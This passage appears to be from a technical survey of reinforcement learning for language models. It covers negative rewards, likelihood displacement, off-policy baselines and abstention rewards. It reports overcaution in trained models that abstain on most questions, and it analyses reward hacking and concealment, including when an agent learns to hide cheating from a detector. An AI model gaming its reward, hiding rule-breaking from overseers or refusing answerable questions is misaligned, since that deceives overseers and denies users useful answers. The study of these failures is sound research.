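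The results on 256 tries are imprecise because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 53.3% and 50.0% is one problem. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess can count as a solution when a model has 256 tries. The GRPO and PPO runs also included a small penalty for departing from the original model, while the one-sided runs did not. The MATH results are stronger evidence, and a smaller experiment by Deng and colleagues is consistent with them. Removing the negative updates from GRPO lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%.

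#### Where the probability goes

Zhu and colleagues explain the result using logits, the scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next token. If the sampled token has probability π and another token v has probability πᵥ, a penalty lowers the sampled token's logit in proportion to π(1 − π) and raises v's logit in proportion to ππᵥ. A reward moves both logits in the opposite direction.

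Suppose the model is about to write a digit. In one case it writes "6", which turns out to be wrong, and in the other it writes "7", which turns out to be right. One update with a step size of 1 gives these probabilities:

| Token | Before | After a penalty for "6" | After a reward for "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 41% | 43% |
| 7 | 30% | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 15% | 17% | 14% |
| 9 | 5% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

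The reward and the penalty raise the probability of "7" by about the same amount. But if "2" leads to a right answer by another route, the penalty makes that route more likely and the reward makes it less likely. Over many steps, rewards concentrate probability on the solutions the model has already found, while penalties spread it over the alternatives that already had a reasonable probability. Penalties also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

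The explanation implies that a penalty can't do much for a right answer the model is very unlikely to produce, because it raises the probability of each other token in proportion to that token's current probability. Zhu's team used Qwen models because those models already reason well, and left open how others would respond. Performance also declined when the team trained on wrong answers alone for hundreds of steps.

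They fixed this by still rewarding right answers, but multiplying that reward by 0.1. This version scored 76.6% on MATH in one try and 96.7% within 256 tries, and did not decline with longer training. *AGPO* (2026), which proposes another way to rebalance the rewards for right and wrong answers, describes the weighting as a reward of +λ for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The weighting works only without GRPO's normalisation, which would turn rewards of +0.1 and −1 back into the advantages in the first table.

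### When a penalty lowers the right answer too

The calculation with four digits assumes that training can adjust each token's score separately. In a real network, all tokens and answers share parameters, so making one answer less likely can also make similar answers less likely.

This problem first became clear in preference training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and increases the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's. This ratio can grow even if both probabilities fall. If the preferred response drops from 40% to 20% and the rejected one from 40% to 2%, the ratio rises from 1 to 10, but the total probability of all other responses rises from 20% to 78%.

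In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this "likelihood displacement" and show that it can occur with a single question and one-word answers. They trained three models to say whether they agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and other words, including "Maybe", "No" and "Never", became more likely.

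When the preferred and rejected words are similar, preference training can raise the score of a word with the opposite meaning. A model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, h, and each word as another list. A word's score is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. Preference training moves h in the direction of the preferred word minus the rejected one. In a simple example, the preferred word "No" is (3, 1), the rejected word "Never" is (4, −1) and "Yes" is (−3, 1), where the first number is above zero for words with a negative meaning. "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 2). Adding this to h changes the score of "No" by −3 + 2 = −1, that of "Never" by −4 − 2 = −6 and that of "Yes" by 3 + 2 = +5. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both, because the subtraction removed most of the negative meaning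 that "No" and "Never" share.

The same effect can undo safety training. Razin's team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a benchmark called SORRY-Bench fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had shifted probability from the preferred refusals to responses that complied. They then scored each pair of responses by how similar the model's internal representations of the two were. Leaving out the most similar pairs prevented the drop and worked better than adding ordinary training on the preferred responses.

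#### Nearly right answers in GRPO

Deng and colleagues looked for this effect in GRPO. For each question, they started from the same model, made a single update on eight answers, and measured how the probability of the right answers changed. The probability hardly rose for some questions and fell for others. When they removed the negative updates, the gains on the worst-affected questions were often several times larger. This didn't hold for every question, and in one of the three models the negative updates sometimes made the right answers more likely.

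Wrong answers to the affected questions tended to be almost right. One question was to count the odd positive numbers that are also primes below 30. The wrong answer listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of the intersection, giving 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every token of such an answer equally, including words like "odd", "prime" and "intersection" that also belong in a correct answer.

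Deng's team therefore estimate how much penalizing each token in a wrong answer would harm the right answers, and reduce the penalty on the most harmful tokens. This raised average scores in all five comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points. The largest gain is not very reliable because it came mainly from AMC, where the score rose from 35.0% to 47.5%, while scores on two larger benchmarks fell.

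Leaving out nearly right answers might discard the most useful mistakes. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and it trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. A near miss shows exactly where an argument fails, but it also shares more text with a correct argument than other wrong answers do, so penalizing all of it can discourage correct steps too. Reducing the penalty token by token is meant to prevent this while still letting the model learn from the error.

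*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools, and proves that, besides similarity, the harm to right answers also grows when the model assigns the wrong answer a low probability. Such an answer produces a large update because the penalty on a token is stronger when the token's probability is low. In the formula from Zhu's team, the factor π makes updates on low-probability tokens small, but the usual policy-gradient update follows the logarithm of the probability, which removes that factor.

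### Old answers

Wrong answers that the current model is unlikely to give are common when the training data come from an earlier version of the model. Large training systems often use such data because generating and checking answers can take minutes or hours. This is called off-policy training, while on-policy training uses answers from the current model.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, show that the choice of baseline affects what a model learns off-policy, although it doesn't on-policy. Write μ(y) for the probability of answer y under the old model, π(y) for its probability under the current model, r̄ for the old model's average reward and b for the baseline. If training can adjust the score of each answer separately, the average change in the score of y is proportional to

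μ(y)[r(y) − b] − π(y)[r̄ − b].

With fresh answers, μ equals π and b cancels out, which leaves π(y)[r(y) − r̄], so the push on a wrong answer fades as the answer becomes rare. With old answers, the first term doesn't fade, because the wrong answer keeps appearing in the data as often as the old model produced it. If wrong answers earn 0 and b is above 0, their scores keep falling. The second term matters most for the right answers. If b is below r̄, this term pushes an answer's score down more strongly as the answer becomes more probable, which can keep one right answer from crowding out the others. If b equals r̄, as it does when the baseline is the group average, the second term is zero, and the answer with the largest first term eventually takes all the probability.

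Suppose the old model gave right answer A 20% of the time, right answer B 10% of the time and wrong answer C 70% of the time, so that r̄ is 0.3. If training continues on these data until it settles, the formula leads to these probabilities:

| Baseline | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 55% | 27.5% | 17.5% |
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

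At 0.3, B disappears even though it is right. When answers can be partly right, a common, fairly good answer can likewise displace a rare, better one. Arnal and colleagues prove that the model improves on the old one whenever the baseline is below r̄. For off-policy training, they recommend a baseline somewhat below r̄, which gives more weight to successes and less to failures. A very low baseline is safe but makes learning slow, and in this example it leaves some probability on the wrong answer. Arnal and colleagues report that tests with Llama 8B and Qwen 3B supported the theory.

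*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that in the simplest case, with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, updates from old wrong answers push the model as far from those answers as possible. The scores the model gives them can fall without limit, and the model eventually produces degenerate text. According to the paper, common remedies, including baselines, work by partly ignoring the wrong answers, which limits how much a model can learn from old data.

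Lowering the baseline also pulls the current model π back towards the old model μ, because it changes the update by an amount proportional to μ(y) − π(y). *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both describe this change as an added term that makes the model imitate its earlier answers. The benefit may therefore come as much from staying close to the data as from treating right and wrong answers differently.

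An independent comparison gave mixed results. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), the lower baseline raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 46.4% with GRPO to 48.4%. Scores rose on four of them, including MATH500 (from 70.2% to 79.2%), but fell on the three sets of competition problems, AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25.

The size of the negative updates can also change when the baseline stays the same. *ASymPO* (2026), which deals with systems that generate answers and update the model at the same time, notes that updates can be unbalanced even when the advantages add up to zero, because each answer's contribution to the training objective also depends on its probability under the current model. Wrong answers that have become much less probable than the right ones can dominate the objective and make training unstable.

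### Letting the model abstain

A model can also answer "I don't know", but if that earns the same reward as a wrong answer, guessing never scores lower and may score higher. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason models confidently state falsehoods. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit for abstaining, though possibly less than for a fair answer that contained a falsehood.

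They propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability c expects

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above 0 only if c is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3 and at 0.9 it costs 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which doesn't match its formula.) With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and should abstain, while one that is 90% sure expects 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6 and should answer.

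#### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. It used GRPO, where only the differences between the rewards matter. In a group with one "I don't know" and seven wrong answers, all advantages are 0 if every response earns −1. If abstaining earns 0 instead, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38, so the model can learn even from a group with no correct answers.

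GRPO encourages abstaining when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, and discourages it when the reverse is true. With two right answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers, the average reward is −0.25 and abstaining has an advantage of +0.30. With five right answers, two abstentions and one wrong answer, the average is +0.5 and the advantage of abstaining is −0.71. The first example contradicts Wei's team, who describe any group with a right answer as one that discourages abstaining.

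Training used questions from the CRAG benchmark, and testing used CRAG and three other benchmarks. The table shows average results for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with access to retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two-valued reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstaining. Compared with it, the three-valued reward lowered the share of wrong answers by about 29 percentage points and the share of right answers by about 8. The paper's main measure, "truthfulness", is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This is also the average reward the model received in three-valued training, so its high score is less surprising than the fall in wrong answers. The ranking on CRAG stayed the same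 when Wei and colleagues gave abstentions half a point or took half a point away.

#### Too much abstaining

A model can also avoid mistakes by refusing to answer. Wei's team compared their method, TruthRL, with R-Tuning, which uses no reinforcement learning. For R-Tuning, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" on every training question that the model got wrong in all 256 attempts, and trained the model to reproduce the resulting labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the training data, the model then abstained on 91.3% of problems, and its share of right answers fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. TruthRL abstained on only 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right.

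TruthRL led to more abstention in another test. Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B trained with TruthRL abstained on about 91% of the questions in MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions take several steps to answer. Its share of right answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%, and its share of wrong answers fell from 76.7% to 5.3%.

The reward for abstaining controls this trade-off. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a reward of a for abstaining sets the threshold at (1 + a)/2. Wei's team tried three values with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG:

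| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the abstention reward from 0 to +0.5 increased abstentions by 9.7 percentage points, while right answers fell by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6. At the resulting 75% threshold, the model should also withhold answers that have a 50% to 75% chance of being right. About 63% of the net loss was right answers, which is within that range. The paper calls the increase in abstentions excessive, but whether it is too cautious depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

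Since that harm varies between users, Kalai and colleagues want each question's instructions to state the threshold, so that one model can adapt to every user. Training a model to do this is harder than training it with a fixed penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that models trained with an earlier method, which put thresholds in the prompt, failed to learn distinct behaviour for different thresholds, and it proposes a new method to address this.

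Grading errors also move the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an exact-match grader may reject a valid answer that is missing from the reference list. If a grader rejects 10% of right answers and never accepts a wrong one, a model that is right with probability c earns the point with probability 0.9c. With a penalty of 3, answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if c is above 83%, so the model learns to abstain on questions its designer wanted it to answer.

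## Proxy gaming under combined reward signals

Penalties, comparisons and curved reward scales change the proxy that a learner maximises. They can make the proxy harder to game by bringing it closer to what the designer wants, or by stopping the learner from over-optimising it.

### Proxies that rule out gaming

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and the true reward "hackable" if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, they are "unhackable", and a learner that raises its proxy return can never lower its true return.

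One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers the reverse. If it gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two sets of rooms in the wrong order.

That changes if the robot can act at random. If it cleans only the attic, it scores 1 on the proxy and its work is worth 1 to the owner. If it always cleans the kitchen and randomly cleans the attic half the time, it averages 0.5 on the proxy, but its work is worth an average of 1.5 to the owner.

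Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if all random policies are allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because each reward function sets exchange rates between actions. Suppose the proxy gives 2 for action X and 1 for action Y, while the true reward is 1 for each. Replacing three Y's with two X's raises the proxy from 3 to 4 but lowers the true reward from 3 to 2. Random policies can mix actions in any proportion, so whenever the two exchange rates differ, some swap raises one reward and lowers the other.

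The problem remains even when considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic. But if the designer limits the agent to a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, as with the fixed sets of rooms.

### What a penalty changes

Skalse and colleagues' theorem also applies to proxies with penalties, which they do not discuss, because a proxy with a penalty is still a reward function. The penalty sets one more exchange rate, which has to be exactly right. Suppose a designer values each clean office at 1 and each broken vase at −5. With a penalty of 3 per vase, a robot would break one to clean four more offices, which adds 1 to the proxy but subtracts 1 from the true reward. With a penalty of 7, it would not break a vase to clean six more offices, although the designer would accept that trade. Only a penalty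 of 5 makes the rankings agree, and only if the proxy leaves out nothing else. The penalty for riding away from the goal stopped the bicycle from circling because it exactly cancelled the faulty bonus.

Potential-based shaping doesn't help either. It preserves the ranking of policies, so a flawed proxy stays just as hackable as before.

An inexact penalty can still prevent much of the damage. Suppose the robot has three plans:

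| Plan | Offices cleaned | Vases broken | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, penalty of 3 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Hasty | 16 | 1 | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Reckless | 20 | 3 | 20 | 11 | 5 |

With the penalty, the robot chooses the hasty plan instead of the reckless one, which raises the true reward from 5 to 11. The proxy is still hackable because it ranks the hasty plan above the careful one.

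*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that distinguishes these cases. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a chosen reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy cleans 10 offices and breaks nothing, for a true reward of 10. The proxy without a penalty is hackable because maximising it earns a true reward of only 5. Maximising the proxy with the penalty earns 11, so that proxy is not hackable.

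Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts every behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true reward, even if training would never find it. They give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may therefore be harmless in practice, particularly if the designer limits how hard the learner optimises it.

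### Subtracting the score of a reference answer

When a language model learns from human preferences, a second network, the reward model, usually predicts how much people would like each answer. Its score is a proxy, and the language model can raise it with answers that people would not like. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have the language model write several reference answers to each question before reinforcement learning starts. During training, the reward for each new answer is its score minus the average score of the reference answers to the same question.

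Subtracting the references' average score from each answer's reward can't change which answer scores highest. Suppose three possible answers to a question score 4, 6 and 9, and the references average 5. The new rewards are −1, 1 and 4. If the third answer has no substance but many phrases that the reward model overrates, it still scores highest. Across all questions, the subtraction lowers every policy's average reward by the same amount, so the new proxy is exactly as hackable as the old one.

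Any protection must therefore come from how training proceeds. The references act as a baseline for each question, which may provide some protection by reducing noise. PPO already learns its own baseline, so this benefit should be largest while that baseline is still inaccurate.

Shen and colleagues also argue that the comparison gives less weight to questions on which the reward model is unreliable. Suppose the reward model accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones. If the share of good answers rises from 50% to 80%, the share of all answers it accepts rises from 55% to 76%. Unreliable scoring therefore shrinks the measured gain from 30 points to 21. But the raw score also rises by 21 points, so the subtraction does not cause the shrinkage.

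The paper reports a test of the method on Llama 7B with five reference answers per question. GPT-4 compared the resulting model's answers with those of a model trained by ordinary PPO, and people decided the cases in which GPT-4 declared a tie or contradicted itself. On prompts that tested harmlessness, the contrastive model won 32.4% of comparisons and lost 14.7%. On a separate safety dataset, it won 36.7% and lost 30.6%. The results for helpfulness are less clear, because the paper gives a lead of 23 points in one table and 18.5 in another.

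In the second of those tables, the lead in helpfulness grew from 2.9 points with one reference answer to 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five. This fits the noise explanation, since an average of five scores varies less than a single score. In another test on a Mistral 7B model, prompts designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded 4.3% of the time after contrastive training and 11.6% after ordinary PPO.

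However, Shen and colleagues also multiplied the contrastive reward by a factor that changed during training. This altered the size of the updates and may explain part of the gain. The tests compared only finished models, so they don't show whether the method delays the point at which quality starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising.

### Putting a limit on the comparison

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, looked for that point directly. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), also subtracts a reference score, but then passes the result through an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

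reward = 1/(1 + e^−(score − reference score)).

Under a standard model of preferences, PAR's result for each reference is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new answer to that reference. With several references, PAR averages the results.

| Score above reference | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR reward | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.998 |

PAR's curve always rises, so the highest-scoring answer to a question still gets the highest reward. But PAR can change the ranking of policies because, as with the loss-averse curves, a very high score on some questions can no longer make up for poor results on others. Suppose one model always scores 2 above the reference, while another scores 8 above it on half of the questions by gaming the reward model and 1 below it on the rest. The second model has the higher average score, 3.5 compared with 2, but its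 average PAR reward is only 0.63, compared with 0.88 for the first.

The limit also makes the usual penalty for departing from the original model more effective. Once an answer scores 3 above the reference, further gaming can add less than 0.05 to the reward, so even a small penalty can outweigh that gain.

The subtraction now matters as well, because it places the model's early answers in the middle of the curve, where the slope is steepest and improvements raise the reward most. In the experiments, curves without this centring did worse, and one reference answer worked about as well as ten.

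#### Results with PPO

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through a preference dataset, using different versions of the reward. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The table shows win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for answer length.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% |
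| Score divided by its running standard deviation, after subtracting the running mean | 0.03% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a centred sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Score from an average of several reward models | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

With the unmodified score, the proxy kept rising while the answers became almost worthless. One answer was a meaningless string of technical terms. In another experiment, a model asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no comparison.

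A limit on the reward doesn't by itself explain PAR's success, because clipping also limits the reward and failed completely. The clipping range follows the running mean, so it rises with the scores, whereas PAR compares every answer with a fixed reference. The logarithm of a sigmoid, which has an upper limit but no lower one, also did worse than PAR. During a second training pass, win rates fell for the average of several reward models and for min-max rescaling, while PAR's stayed fairly high.

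Fu and colleagues also checked when the reward model stopped being reliable. Its estimated preference for an answer over the reference tracked the win rate until the estimate reached about 0.8, which corresponds to a score about 1.4 above the reference. Beyond that, higher scores were weak evidence of better quality. PAR's curve flattens in this range.

#### Other models and training methods

The benefit was less consistent in a second set of experiments, which used four base models. Under PPO with the unchanged score, the win rate fell gradually for Gemma2-2B and collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. PAR prevented all three declines. Qwen3-4B's win rate did not decline with either reward. In the two collapses, the proxy score fell along with answer quality, which is a training failure rather than proxy gaming, so PAR's advantage in those runs partly reflects greater stability.

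PAR's effect on gaming is clearer with GRPO, which has no learned baseline. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% under the unchanged score. PAR's proxy and win rate also diverged, but its win rate ended near 62%. With Qwen3-4B, the unchanged score did slightly better than PAR, with a win rate of 84% compared with 81%. Fu and colleagues conclude that much of PAR's benefit comes from keeping PPO's learned baseline stable. They also found that PAR did little to improve the best model from each run. It mainly gives developers more time to stop training before the answers get worse.

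These results rely on language models as judges. In a check of 200 answer pairs, two of the researchers agreed with the automated judge about 75% of the time and with each other 78% of the time.

### Screening each experience

Another approach leaves the reward alone and controls what the agent learns from. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, propose a filter for agents that store their experiences and train on them repeatedly. The agent also learns a reward model that predicts the reward for each action. When the agent receives a reward that differs clearly from this prediction, the filter works as follows:

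1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It simulates the behaviour of both copies and adds up the rewards that the current reward model predicts, plus the agent's current estimate of what follows.
3. It keeps the experience if the copy trained with it scores at least as high as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

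In the Box Moving task, the designer wants the agent to move a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives a reward of +5 each time the agent presses it. The agent gets the most reward by pressing the cell repeatedly, which moves the box down. Its reward model first learned from a version of the task without this fault, so it assigns no bonus to the cell. When the copy of the agent that trains on the +5 reward presses the cell, the reward model gives it a low score, so the filter rejects the experience.

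The method, MCVL, thus uses a counterfactual comparison to choose training data, and the comparison never becomes part of the reward. Opryshko and colleagues tested it on four grid worlds and three simulated robots:

| Task | What the designer wants | Flaw in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | move the box up | a faulty cell pays +5 |
| Absent Supervisor | avoid a forbidden shortcut | no penalty when the supervisor is away |
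| Tomato Watering | water dry tomatoes | a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | collect diamonds, not rocks | a switch makes rocks pay +10 |
| Reacher | move an arm to a target | staying in one small area pays +50 once |
| Ant | walk forward | hard impacts at speed trigger a sensor bonus |
| HalfCheetah | run forward | running fast with the front held low triggers a sensor bonus |

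Ordinary agents exploited these flaws. In all seven tasks, MCVL's final performance, averaged over ten runs, was comparable to that of an agent trained on the true reward. An agent that stopped learning after its initial training did much worse on the robot tasks, so the filter did more than preserve early behaviour.

#### The initial reward model

MCVL depends on initial data without any gaming. For the grid worlds, these data came from versions without the flaw. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they rarely triggered the bonus. In Box Moving, 300 steps of initial training prevented gaming in every run, but without it, MCVL did no better than an ordinary agent.

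Much of the protection may come from this early reward model. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the filter and trained the agent on the predictions of a frozen reward model, it matched an agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The filter mattered where the frozen model contained errors. Without the filter, the agent gamed the reward in Absent Supervisor, and in one Ant run its predicted return rose far above any achievable return while its real performance collapsed.

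If the score for each copy is within ε of its true return, the filter provably rejects every experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. Suppose ε is 1, and the true return is 10 without an experience and 7 with it. In the worst case, the scores are 9 and 8, so the filter still rejects the experience. If the true return with the experience were 8.5, the scores could be 9 and 9.5, and the filter would accept it.

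The proof gives no protection if the early reward model already rewards the wrong behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues mention a boat-racing game in which an agent collected boosts instead of following the track. If the reward model had learned to reward boosts, the filter would accept experiences that led to more of them. In Tomato Watering, the simulation also had to track the real state of the tomatoes, because a simulation based on the agent's observations would have been wrong in the same way as the agent. Checking experiences made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

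A common alternative is to penalise the agent for departing from a known safe policy. The penalty must be large enough to outweigh the reward for gaming but small enough to permit real improvements. In Rocks and Diamonds, Opryshko and colleagues found no penalty size that met both conditions in any of ten runs.

### Penalties for detected cheating

If a system can detect gaming, the designer could punish it instead of discarding the experience. Opryshko and colleagues tried this in Box Moving by replacing the reward in each rejected experience with a large negative one, but it worked less well than discarding. The punished experiences stayed in the agent's memory and discouraged gaming both in the agent and in the two copies that the filter compares. Adding a suspicious experience to one copy then changed its behaviour less, which made new cases of gaming harder to detect.

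A simple calculation shows what a penalty needs in order to work. Suppose cheating gains g and a detected case costs F. If the detector flags cheating with probability q and honest work with probability f, cheating pays when

g > F × (q − f).

Suppose cheating adds g = 2 to an agent's reward, being flagged subtracts F = 10, and the detector flags f = 5% of honest work. If the detector flags open cheating with probability q = 50%, cheating raises the expected penalty by 10 × (0.50 − 0.05) = 4.5, which is more than the agent gains. If the agent learns to hide the cheating and q falls to 10%, the expected penalty rises by only 0.5, so cheating earns more reward than honest work. The penalty would then have to exceed 40 to deter it. If the detector flags hidden cheating no more often than honest work, no penalty is large enough. Punishing detected cheating can therefore reduce cheating or teach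 an agent to conceal it.

### Goals with an upper limit

Some goals have a target level, and exceeding it is a failure. For example, a person needs a certain amount of food, and more is not always better. A reward that decreases as the measure moves away from the target in either direction would remove the incentive to keep raising the measure indefinitely.

Language models can have difficulty keeping a quantity near its target or balancing several goals, even when the feedback describes these aims clearly. In simple long-running tests, models often did well at first, then ignored the target and started to maximise a single quantity. Their mistakes followed this same pattern, so they hadn't simply become incoherent. The tests did not train any models on rewards with a target, so they don't show whether such training would prevent the problem.

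### Rewards that depend on more than behaviour

Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* that researchers need to study new kinds of reward function, not just adjust existing ones. Nearly all current reward functions are what he calls "behaviorist", meaning they depend only on visible actions and the state of the world. Under such a reward function, a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. He expects an agent that is repeatedly rewarded after breaking rules in secret to learn that doing so is good, and then to apply this lesson to far more dangerous acts.

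Byrnes points to human social instincts as evidence that other rewards are possible. People can feel pride or shame by imagining how a friend would see them, even when nobody is watching. He proposes that the brain's reward system responds partly to what a person is thinking. In his simpler example, if the brain penalised only the sight of a spider, people would learn to end the penalty by closing their eyes. If it also penalises the belief that a spider is nearby, the penalty continues when their eyes are closed.

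This is a hypothesis about the brain, and Byrnes does not claim to have turned it into a working design for machines. A reward based on an agent's internal state would also be a measurement, so the agent might learn to game that too. Byrnes considers stopping some updates to an agent's goals before the goals fit a flawed reward too closely. He thinks this could help but would create new problems, such as making the result depend on the order in which the agent learned things.

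An opposing view is that developers will have to solve much of this problem anyway. An agent that games its reward may write papers that look convincing but are wrong, or code that passes its tests but doesn't work. If such failures become more common as training intensifies, nobody could build a highly capable system without finding better ways to specify what it should do, and the same methods could help make it safe. The success of pure reinforcement learning in board games doesn't refute this view, because the rules of a game make its reward unusually hard to exploit.

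Developers could withhold the reward until they had checked that the code worked. This would make rewards rarer and learning harder. It would help developers fix the failures that customers notice, but it wouldn't address cases where an agent breaks a rule and nobody finds out.
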